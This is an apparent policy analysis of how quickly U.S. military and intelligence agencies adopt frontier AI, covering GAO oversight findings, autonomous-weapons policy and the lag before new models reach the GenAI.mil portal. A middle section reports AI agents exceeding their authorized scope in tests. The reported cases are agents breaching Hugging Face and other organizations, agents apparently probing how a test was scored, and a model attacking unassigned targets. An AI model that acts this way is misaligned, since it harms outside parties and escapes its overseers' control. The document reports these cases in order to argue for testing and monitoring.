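The U.S. military has often owned a technology for years before using it widely. Sarah Kreps's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) gives two Cold War examples, the early laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War and the Navy's first attempts to link ships in a networked battle-management system. Both worked before they became central to operations. She blames the delays on long testing, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine, the agreed way a military fights.

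The example of laser-guided bombs can also support the opposite conclusion. American pilots had attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam since 1965, flying hundreds of sorties without putting it out of use for long. In May 1972, a strike with laser-guided bombs brought down one of its spans. The air force had a better bomb but had not reorganized. Doctrine took much longer to catch up, and precision weapons became famous only with the Gulf War of 1991. The same technology could change a single difficult task at once, but it could change the whole force only over decades.

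Kreps thinks doctrine used to hold technology back, but soldiers now use AI before there is a doctrine for it. Project Maven went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year, and commanders in Ukraine and Israel have used new AI systems in combat while procedures were still catching up. This counts against a simple version of the absorption argument, in which nothing happens until the institution changes.

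Kreps's examples weaken Horowitz's argument less. He expected Maven to be easy to adopt, and most of her other examples are also systems for finding targets or coordinating drones, which speed up work that soldiers already do. She shows that armed forces can start using AI quickly, but she is much less confident that they use it well. She warns that allied units given the same intelligence may act on an AI recommendation at different speeds because each sets its own threshold for trusting it.

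### When the model does the work itself

The historical comparisons share a weakness because, unlike the earlier technologies, an AI model might do some of the work needed for agencies to absorb it. People had to rearrange factory floors to use dynamos and interpret the film from the U-2's camera. A model that works alone for several hours might write the software that links two databases, convert twenty years of maintenance records into one format, or read every photograph and send the doubtful ones to a person.

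Frontier AI might also fit more easily into existing organizations. Agencies already know how to give a contractor a task, wait and check the result. By METR's measure, the best models succeed about half the time at tasks that take human experts 16 hours. On Horowitz's own theory, a tool that takes over whole tasks without disturbing anyone's status should spread quickly. The gains from electricity came late because factory owners had to replace machinery and rebuild workshops, which an agency with a working network doesn't have to do.

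This reply has practical limits. A model cannot recover stock figures that no one entered, and it cannot authorize itself to read another office's files. Security concerns are already delaying the use of AI agents in some agencies. Someone also has to check a model's work on long tasks, and there is a lot to check if the model fails half the time. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz said that a general chatbot trained on internet data would not help anyone spot a Russian missile launch sooner, because that job needs specialized data.

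The reply is most convincing for cyber operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The comparison is loose, but if Ratcliffe is even partly right, the model provides most of the capability. A small team can use it, the work happens almost entirely on computers, and the result is easy to check because an attempt to break into a system either succeeds or fails. As with the Thanh Hoa bridge, the task is to apply a better tool to one well-defined target.

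This advantage is probably greater for attackers than for defenders. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to get the hospital or power company that runs the software to test and install a repair, sometimes by shutting down equipment that people depend on. A better model finds the flaw sooner, but the repair still depends on how fast the organization can make it. The absorption argument therefore holds for much of cyber defence even if it fails for attack.

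### Evidence that would decide the question

A fair trial would vary the model and the preparation separately. An agency could take similar offices and give some the newest model and others one from a year earlier. Within each group, it would prepare only half the offices, by connecting their data and training their staff. If the newest model made little difference in the unprepared offices, Berntsen would be right that they had other problems to fix first. If it improved their work about as much as preparation did, the case for faster access would be much stronger. The newest model might also help prepared offices far more than unprepared ones, in which case an agency that paid for only the model or only the preparation would waste much of its money.

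The Pentagon could learn something similar more cheaply. When it adds a new model to GenAI.mil, prepared and unprepared offices can start using it at about the same time. Officials could compare how long staff reports took in each group, and how many errors reviewers found in them, before and after the change. Counts of users or prompts would not help, since people can use a model constantly without doing their jobs any better. Before any such comparison, officials should ask, as Horowitz suggests, what was doing the job before the model and how well. A model with a 10% error rate is a poor replacement for an analyst who is wrong 5% of the time but a good one for an analyst who is wrong 20% of the time.

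Officials would have to decide before the trial which offices count as ready, to avoid the circular reasoning that Horowitz warns of. Otherwise supporters of the absorption argument could explain away any disappointing result, and critics could say that the next model would fix it.

In cyber work, the agency should record how many serious flaws its team finds each month and how long system owners take to repair them. If a new model triples the number of flaws found but each repair takes as long as before, the agency is not much safer.

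## The case that haste is the greater danger

Other critics think agencies already deploy AI faster than they can test or supervise it, whereas the two previous arguments assume that agencies would be better off using frontier AI sooner or more thoroughly. Military Times reports that on 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of their "growing concern" that agencies had put AI adoption ahead of effective governance.

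Some of these critics did much to bring AI into the military. Jack Shanahan founded Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, the forerunner of the CDAO. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he says he is all for speed, but that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

### The defence of "imperfect alignment"

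The Department of War's January strategy takes the opposite view, that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Hegseth said nearly the same thing that month in a speech at SpaceX, which NPR quotes in a story published by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what its makers and users intend. Hegseth made the remark while complaining about slow "staffing and committee cycles", so he may partly have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. But the AI meaning fits the rest of the strategy. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* reports that the document does not mention ethical use and titles its section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

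The best defence of the sentence is that no company has built a perfectly aligned model, so an agency that waited for one would never adopt AI. Agencies therefore have to decide how much misbehaviour to accept, and for which jobs. An old intrusion detection system may also miss more intrusions than a flawed new one.

The harm from delay is easy to overlook, because nobody investigates an attack that an unapproved tool might have caught. An order to favour speed could correct for the incentives to wait that Vaintrob describes. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports a claim by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the department has historically under-deployed AI.

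Some faults also show up only in use, so waiting delays their discovery. The strategy calls for the department to "weaponize learning speed" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*) and requires measures of how new AI affects the mission.

This is a good argument for letting staff try a summarizing tool whose mistakes they can spot and correct. It is much weaker for a weapon or an agent that can change files on a secret network. The strategy's sentence doesn't distinguish between these uses. The argument from learning also depends on someone monitoring the system in use, because an agency can't learn from errors it doesn't record.

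### GAO's review of ten projects

The best evidence on oversight of the Pentagon's AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The GAO reviewed "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted five ethical principles in 2020. In 2021 the deputy secretary added six tenets, which cover governance, users' trust, testing and monitoring over a product's life, requirements, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and training. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The tenets aren't binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are in a memo, not a department instruction.

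GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 parts of the department, asking each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online summary of the review, lists the 10 parts as the five armed services in the Pentagon, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

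| Answer | Officials, out of 10 | Likely range for all projects, if the 10 had been a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| Did not know whether the system would be continuously monitored after fielding | 3 | 7% to 65% |

The last column gives standard 95% confidence ranges, which GAO did not calculate. The ranges are too wide to show whether poor monitoring is rare or normal at the Pentagon, and the sample was not random. GAO cautioned that the 10 cases cannot show how widely its findings apply, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

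Even 10 cases can show that the department has work to do. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

Some of the answers are hard to interpret. The four officials who had not identified risks could be more worrying than the six who had, since those six may have done their jobs properly. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage, which might explain why an official did not yet know about monitoring. Most of the 10 had at least begun to apply the tenets, and nine had set up oversight bodies or started to.

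The survey also ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, five months before Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot show the strategy's effects. At most it shows how well prepared the department was when he told it to speed up.

The figures on staff and unfinished work come from the department's own records and officials, so they do not have the sampling problem. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were incomplete.

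The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department share what they learn, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that period that more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter defining roles or how often it meets. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also found that agencies did not regularly collect and share what they learned from buying AI.

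Officials blamed the gap in meetings on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council had stopped meeting before Trump took office, so Hegseth's push for speed cannot have caused the gap. But the department then ordered faster adoption while the office in charge of checking was understaffed. Since August 2025, that office's parent, the CDAO, has reported to Michael, one of the main advocates of speed. That could give the office more influence over new projects, or make it harder for its staff to object.

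The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

These are measures of procedure rather than harm, and an office with three people might do better work than a fully staffed one. The review is good evidence that the Pentagon's capacity for oversight has lagged behind its ambitions, but it does not show that any of the 10 systems is dangerous.

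### Models that exceed their authorized scope

Some frontier models do things nobody authorized, which is the technical reason for caution. For example, an agent with permission to test one computer might attack another to help finish its task. Developers have disclosed several such cases in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic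 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

OpenAI then dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

A newer model can be worse in this respect. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The public version has those safeguards, but a security agency may well want fewer restrictions for its cyber teams, and its version would then be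 closer to the one the institute tested.

This complicates the usual argument about access lag, which assumes the newest model is the best. A month's delay does an agency little harm, and it is worthwhile if testers find that the new model often goes beyond the limits set for it.

All of these cases come from tests or training, often with models assigned hacking tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would overstep while summarizing reports. A chatbot with no access to other systems can also do little harm by overstepping. The greater concern is the kind of project Hegseth has ordered, in which agents help with battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

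Classified networks are isolated, which limits how far an agent could stray. Inside one, though, an agent could open files that its user has no right to see, and staff might take longer to notice because they assume the network is safe. An agency can reduce the danger by restricting what an agent may reach, recording what it does and making sure someone can stop it. In 2020 the department made the ability to switch off a misbehaving system part of its ethical principles. If the systems are agents, it is therefore more serious that the three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor them.

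### The civil-liberties objection

Reliability testing would not settle EPIC's objection, because a surveillance system can work perfectly and still violate people's rights. EPIC mainly complains that Trump abolished Biden's framework and put nothing comparable in its place. That framework forbade, for example, tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and it required precautions for uses that were legal but risky. Trump's memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, which the law already prohibited.

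EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The White House does use that phrase when it refers to privacy law, but in the same sentence it requires agencies to respect constitutional protections, without limiting them to citizens.

Haste makes these problems harder to fix. People wrongly flagged by a secret system usually do not know it, so they cannot complain, and courts seldom hear their cases. Much of the protection therefore has to come from checks before the system goes into use.

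Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum keeps more of them than its rhetoric suggests. Trump kept human responsibility, the chain of command and testing, and experts from both parties have long argued for a clear line of human accountability. Michael Klare, an arms-control writer, goes further in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). He reads the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a more cautious administration.

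Horowitz is right about the principles, and EPIC is right that the detailed rules are gone. But in his article with Nguyen, Horowitz also says the White House has spent 18 months acting as if executive power had no limits, so people may not believe its promises of accountability. His argument for continuity is therefore about the text, and it does little to reassure anyone who distrusts the people applying it.

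EPIC wrote four days after Trump signed the memorandum, when the new governance policy for AI on national security systems was not due for almost another three months. Trump told officials to make that policy as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, which require minimum precautions for high-impact AI. A policy that included those precautions would answer much of EPIC's complaint.

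### Whether testing slows adoption

The Pentagon assumed in its 2022 Responsible AI plan that safety work would speed adoption by building trust. Sullivan later made the same argument about rules. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO also links responsible practices to faster adoption. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do.

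Supporters of testing assert more often than they measure that it speeds adoption by building trust. This is clearly not true of every tool, since millions of people began using chatbots without waiting for a safety report. Trust probably matters more when a mistake could kill someone or expose a source, because a commander who doubts a targeting system may ignore it even after the department has paid for it. Testing can also show that operators trust a system too much, and in that case it should slow their use of it.

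Testing a system before fielding it can save time overall. Suppose a thorough test takes one month, and a serious failure after fielding would make the agency suspend the system for six. Testing is then faster on average if it cuts the chance of such a failure by more than about 17 percentage points. If the test takes two weeks, the threshold is about 8 points. Few office tools are that risky, but an agent with wide access might be. This rough calculation counts only lost time, so for a weapon that might hit the wrong people, testing would be worthwhile even if the risk of failure were much lower.

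A failure can delay AI development, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A less careful company might have kept training and avoided any delay until the next incident.

How much time testing takes also depends on when it starts, and problems found at the end are the most expensive to fix. A separate GAO analysis found that the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of the best practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, but its policies for major weapons programmes mostly lacked them.

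The department has found ways to shorten checks without dropping them. For counter-drone systems, officials must treat delay as an operational risk but may still refuse approval if they document why. The services will not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a department release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That works well for a jammer that stays the same for years, but it would help less with frontier models, because each new version may behave differently and the old results may not apply.

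The Pentagon has also added safeguards while pushing for speed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, a person must approve changes AI makes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. The same document promotes AI as a way to deliver software faster.

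### The overdue directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human action is Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It requires that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about limits on autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts, but according to Defense One it did not explicitly rescind the preference for human control. Commanders could differ in how they interpret the two policies together.

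The update that Trump ordered was due by 3 September 2026, with annual reviews after that. Horowitz thought an update made sense because the technology had changed. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, and recommended updating the existing definitions.

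The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one internally. Meanwhile, it moved ahead with its plans for the weapons themselves. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, and the next day the Army told its staff to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported further deadlines on 2 December.

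In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders promised to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter did not say when operational testing would begin. If a weapon picks the wrong targets, that should be discovered before combat, which is why the 2023 directive calls for realistic testing before a weapon is fielded.

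## How long new models take to reach military and intelligence users

Officials rarely name the version of a model they have installed, so nobody outside the government can calculate exactly how far behind the frontier its staff are working. The published dates show a shorter wait for an update from an existing supplier than for models from new ones. In spring 2026, Pentagon staff got a new version of Google's Gemini about eight weeks after commercial customers did. Google was already supplying the GenAI.mil portal. ChatGPT and Grok were new to the portal, and each took about seven months from announcement to launch. Classified networks are harder to follow, and the intelligence agencies have published very little.

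### What the 30-day target requires

In the January strategy, Hegseth's Department of War ordered the CDAO to "establish a delivery and integration cadence with AI vendors" that would let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth did not promise that every new model would be on every network within that time. The strategy makes meeting this target "a primary procurement criterion" for buying models in future. The target therefore works mainly through purchasing, since a company that cannot deliver new versions quickly should find it harder to win a contract.

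Hegseth also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion, equal in rank to speed, and told the CDAO to produce benchmarks for it within 90 days. He did not explain how a buyer should choose between a fast supplier that scores badly on those benchmarks and a slow one that scores well.

He also did not define "deployed". He wanted GenAI.mil to offer models at all classification levels, but did not say whether the 30-day target applies to each level separately. If a model reached the unclassified portal in 30 days and the top-secret network in 300, officials could plausibly say they had met the target.

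The CDAO should be able to say how long new models take to reach military users. Hegseth told it to measure "deployment velocity" for its pace-setting projects, which include GenAI.mil, and to report the results to the deputy secretary every month. If staff have done that, the Pentagon has the figures, but its launch announcements give the number of users instead.

### From announcement to arrival

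When the Pentagon named the model version, the table counts days from the model's public release, which gives the access lag. When it did not, the table counts from the Pentagon's announcement, which shows only how long the department took to deliver what it had promised.

| Model and network | Public release | Announced for Pentagon use | Available to staff | Days elapsed | Company's newest public model that day |
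|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, GenAI.mil (IL5) | Version not named | 9 December 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 0 from announcement | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GenAI.mil (IL5) | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | Late April 2026, after a preview | About 56 from release | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GenAI.mil (IL5) | 17 December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | About 27 April 2026 | About 131 from release | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
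| ChatGPT, GenAI.mil (IL5) | Version not named | 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 from announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Grok, GenAI.mil (IL5) | Version not named | 12 January 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 231 from announcement | Grok 4.6 |
| Models from eight companies, secret and top-secret networks (IL6, IL7) | Versions not named | 1 May 2026 | No official date | At least some in use after 133 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), on 11 September |

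The zero in the first row makes the rollout look faster than it was. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) names the product, Gemini for Government, but not the model version. If staff got Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November, the lag was three weeks, already within the target Hegseth set a month later. If they got Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became generally available in June, the lag was nearly six months.

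The best evidence is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) quotes Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, as saying that GenAI.mil users were getting it "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers". This is the supplier's own figure, but it fits the dates, since the Pentagon's statement came out on 27 April, 58 days after the last day of February. Eight weeks is nearly twice the target, but some staff may have had the model about a month after its release, because staff had already been using a preview version for several weeks.

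At the recent pace of progress, a lag of that length makes little difference, since the newest model could handle tasks only about 1.4 times as long as those the portal's model can.

Pentagon staff waited longer for a less capable Google model than for the more capable one added at the same time. Salcedo (2026) reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* that the Pentagon was also adding Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model. Google had released it more than four months earlier. One case cannot show why the wait was longer, but officials may have cared less about the cheaper model or found it simpler to add both at once.

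The wait for Grok was longer than 231 days if counted from earlier agreements. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, a December 2025 release, announced an agreement with xAI and set a target of "early 2026" for the first deployment. Hegseth announced Grok again on 12 January. Staff waited more than 240 days from the December agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) counts from an earlier contract and puts the wait at more than a year. The Pentagon now calls the supplier Starshield AI.

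None of these figures measures the access lag, because the Pentagon has not said which version of Grok it installed. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported that month in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*. If the portal has that version, the Pentagon met the 30-day target with 11 days to spare, after a delay of more than seven months. If the portal has an older version, the Pentagon may have missed the target by a wide margin.

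ChatGPT followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and work on a version for sensitive unclassified data began that month. On 16 June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the company expected to launch in early July. A company manager told a conference that ChatGPT was "going live extremely soon" (Edwards, 2026: *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*). The Pentagon launched it on 31 August, nearly eight weeks after the forecast date. Three days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

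Announcements like these can mislead even the specialist press. In February, MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* described Grok as the second model to join the portal, although staff could not use it for another six months.

Staff had a frontier model, Gemini, throughout the wait for ChatGPT. The Pentagon wants several suppliers partly so that people can pick a model for the job. One official told Nextgov/FCW (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work. The seven-month wait therefore limited their choice of models but did not put the department seven months behind the frontier.

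The launch date can also make the Pentagon's access look better than it is. The Department of War's release listed chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT as the core of the first version, with more features to follow "over time". It did not mention agents, which Gemini users could already build and which benefit most from the newest models. Navy guidance also forbids entering personally identifiable and protected health information on the portal, even though the portal has IL5 approval, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). A Navy personnel clerk or hospital administrator may therefore have access to a frontier model but be unable to use it for much of their work.

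### The secret and top-secret networks

Officials expected classified access to come quickly. In December 2025, Emil Michael said the Pentagon would start giving its three million users AI tools at different classification levels in the coming "days and weeks", according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025). GenAI.mil launched that week for unclassified work only.

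On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up that works on open-weight models. Oracle joined the same day. The terms allow "lawful operational use". The group does not include Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was about that kind of wording. The eight agreements did not mean eight new frontier models, because Nvidia is mainly a chip maker and the Pentagon knows Oracle and Amazon best for cloud hosting.

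Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that it was unclear when the models would be available or how the department would use them. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told the outlet he expected more models "within the next few months" and wanted GenAI.mil to cover IL6 and IL7 as well as IL5.

OpenAI had already said in March that it had a deal with the Pentagon to deploy models on classified networks, so the May agreement was at least its second announcement of the same aim.

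Accounts conflict on whether GenAI.mil then began hosting the companies' products at classified levels. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an ExecutiveGov article about the head of the CDAO, reported, citing Defense One, that GenAI.mil already hosted products from seven of the companies at IL6 and IL7. But in the same article, Stanley says the department was still "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels". When ChatGPT arrived at the end of August, Military Times described GenAI.mil as an IL5 platform and said the department was developing and testing the classified tools separately. Most likely, someone mistook the May agreements for a working service.

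The next firm evidence dates from 11 September, 133 days after the agreements, when Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had described early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. Some classified networks therefore probably had a replacement model by then. Officials were still planning to move the last of the classified work off Anthropic's models, so some of it was still running on Claude. Neither the May announcement nor Vincent's headline gives the version of any model.

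Classified users had got frontier models earlier by other routes. Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a defence software company, announced that Claude was running in Palantir's secret-level environment. If that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the companies indicated, the lag from public release was about four and a half months. The Pentagon's 133 days in 2026 are counted from an announcement, not a release, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the classified route had become much faster.

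Unclassified users had earlier routes as well. The Air Force built its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, with help from a nonprofit institute, under an unusual partnership agreement that let it avoid ordinary contracting. Services with their own tools then had to move to the department's portal, GenAI.mil. In January 2026 the Navy told its commands to switch by 30 April. At the time the portal offered only Gemini, so a Navy office that already had another supplier's model for sensitive unclassified work could have lost it because of the department's effort to speed up access.

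### Where the days go

Much of ChatGPT's delay came from building a separate environment where it could handle sensitive data. A former defence official who had helped test models for GenAI.mil told Nextgov/FCW that the process was "arduous". Staff have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

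Google had done more of this work beforehand. When GenAI.mil launched, Google Cloud (2025) was already advertising a commercial cloud that the Pentagon had authorized up to IL5. Dahut says Google can get new commercial products approved faster than competitors because it separates government customers from others with software rather than in separate buildings. She is selling the service, but the dates are consistent with her claim, since Gemini 3.1 Pro took 56 days and ChatGPT took 203.

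The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, though, because it sets the other company's update against OpenAI's first installation. The time OpenAI's next update takes would be a better guide. If most of the seven months went to work needed only once, later versions of ChatGPT should arrive in weeks. GPT-6 Astra offered an early test, since a strict reading of the target would have put it on the portal by 3 October. But OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organizations, so officials could reasonably argue that the target period began later.

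More engineers and computing power would help a new supplier get its first model to these users sooner. The speed of later updates depends more on how much of the security review officials repeat for each version.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Navy lieutenant Courtney (2026) describes that review as the largest obstacle. He writes that getting an authority to operate "routinely" takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and concludes that existing processes cannot meet the 30-day target. He gives no source for the range, but if it is right, the Pentagon would miss the target by months even if it signed every contract on the day of a model's release.

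The two main remedies in Hegseth's strategy are rapid reciprocity between parts of the department, which the CDAO is to arrange with the Pentagon's chief information officer, and the Barrier Removal Board.

Courtney doubts that either will be enough. The board meets monthly and deals with obstacles one at a time, after a program office has run into one and complained. It also cannot waive requirements set by Congress, and the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 added more of them. The act calls for a department-wide policy on AI security and a team to develop a common framework for assessing models by June 2027, both of which may be worthwhile safeguards.

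Reciprocity is hard because reviewers approve a system for a particular setting. An AI tool that the Army has approved for its office network still needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it on devices in the field. Test results are also hard to reuse across services because each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would have no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. They would have some reason to start again, since predicting faults in a ship's turbine at sea is a different task, but they might reasonably reuse the checks on the underlying software.

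His main proposal is to match the length of the review to the risk:

| Type of AI | Proposed review |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, summaries and office automation | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| Intelligence aids, logistics and maintenance | 15 days to review another service's certification |
| Weapons, targeting and combat systems | Full testing, under a joint authority |

This would put most of GenAI.mil's uses well inside 30 days. It would also rightly leave weapons outside the target, because a month is too short to test a targeting system properly. The weak point is the boundary between the top two rows, because a chatbot crosses it once it can open files and run code, as GenAI.mil's more than 100,000 user-built agents show. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor differed in how often they attacked targets nobody had assigned, which an automated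 scan for software flaws would not have detected. A 72-hour check could include a test for this, but someone would have to write a new one for each generation of models.

Courtney also thinks officials could approve GenAI.mil as a platform, so that each new model would need less review. That idea has limits, because ChatGPT took seven months even though the portal had been running for two months when the work began. It looks more promising for new versions of models already on the portal.

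The CDAO has begun trying AI on the paperwork. Stanley says generative AI could "do a lot of the compliance tasks" that people now do by typing out long documents. This should help where an engineer spends weeks describing a system's security controls in the required form. It helps less with the NSA's part of the job, where the slow work is thinking of ways to break into the system.

Contract terms can also keep a model from spreading beyond the office that bought it. Courtney notes that the government often accepts the supplier's standard commercial licence, which may limit use to one program, set of users or network. A second service could then have technical permission to install a model but no legal right to. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clauses were due in AI contracts by 8 July 2026, but they deal with what the military may do with a model more than with which offices may have it. They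 also apply to new contracts, so staff may have to review older ones individually. Disagreement over such terms can block a model altogether, as it did when the Pentagon dropped its plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil.

### What buyers told the auditors

The most familiar explanation for the lag is slow government purchasing, which the GAO examined in its April 2026 study of how agencies buy AI. It reviewed 13 purchases in detail: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. It also analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved and Commerce Department staff.

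GAO chose the cases for variety and warned that they do not represent all AI purchases. Only one of the Pentagon's four, NIPRGPT, was a chatbot like those on GenAI.mil. The others were Project Maven; the Army's Project Linchpin, which supplies shared AI infrastructure; and a targeting aid for a new combat vehicle. All the contracts predate Hegseth's strategy. The study is therefore useful for understanding why buying AI is hard, but it is weak evidence of how long a frontier model takes to reach users today.

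Officials at all the agencies described the same six problems.

| Problem | Example given to GAO |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | Veterans Affairs staff struggled to set good criteria for choosing between bids |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The disaster agency FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners, because it had not secured the rights |
| Slow timelines and contract methods | Veterans Affairs leaders said an ordinary contract can take two years to award |
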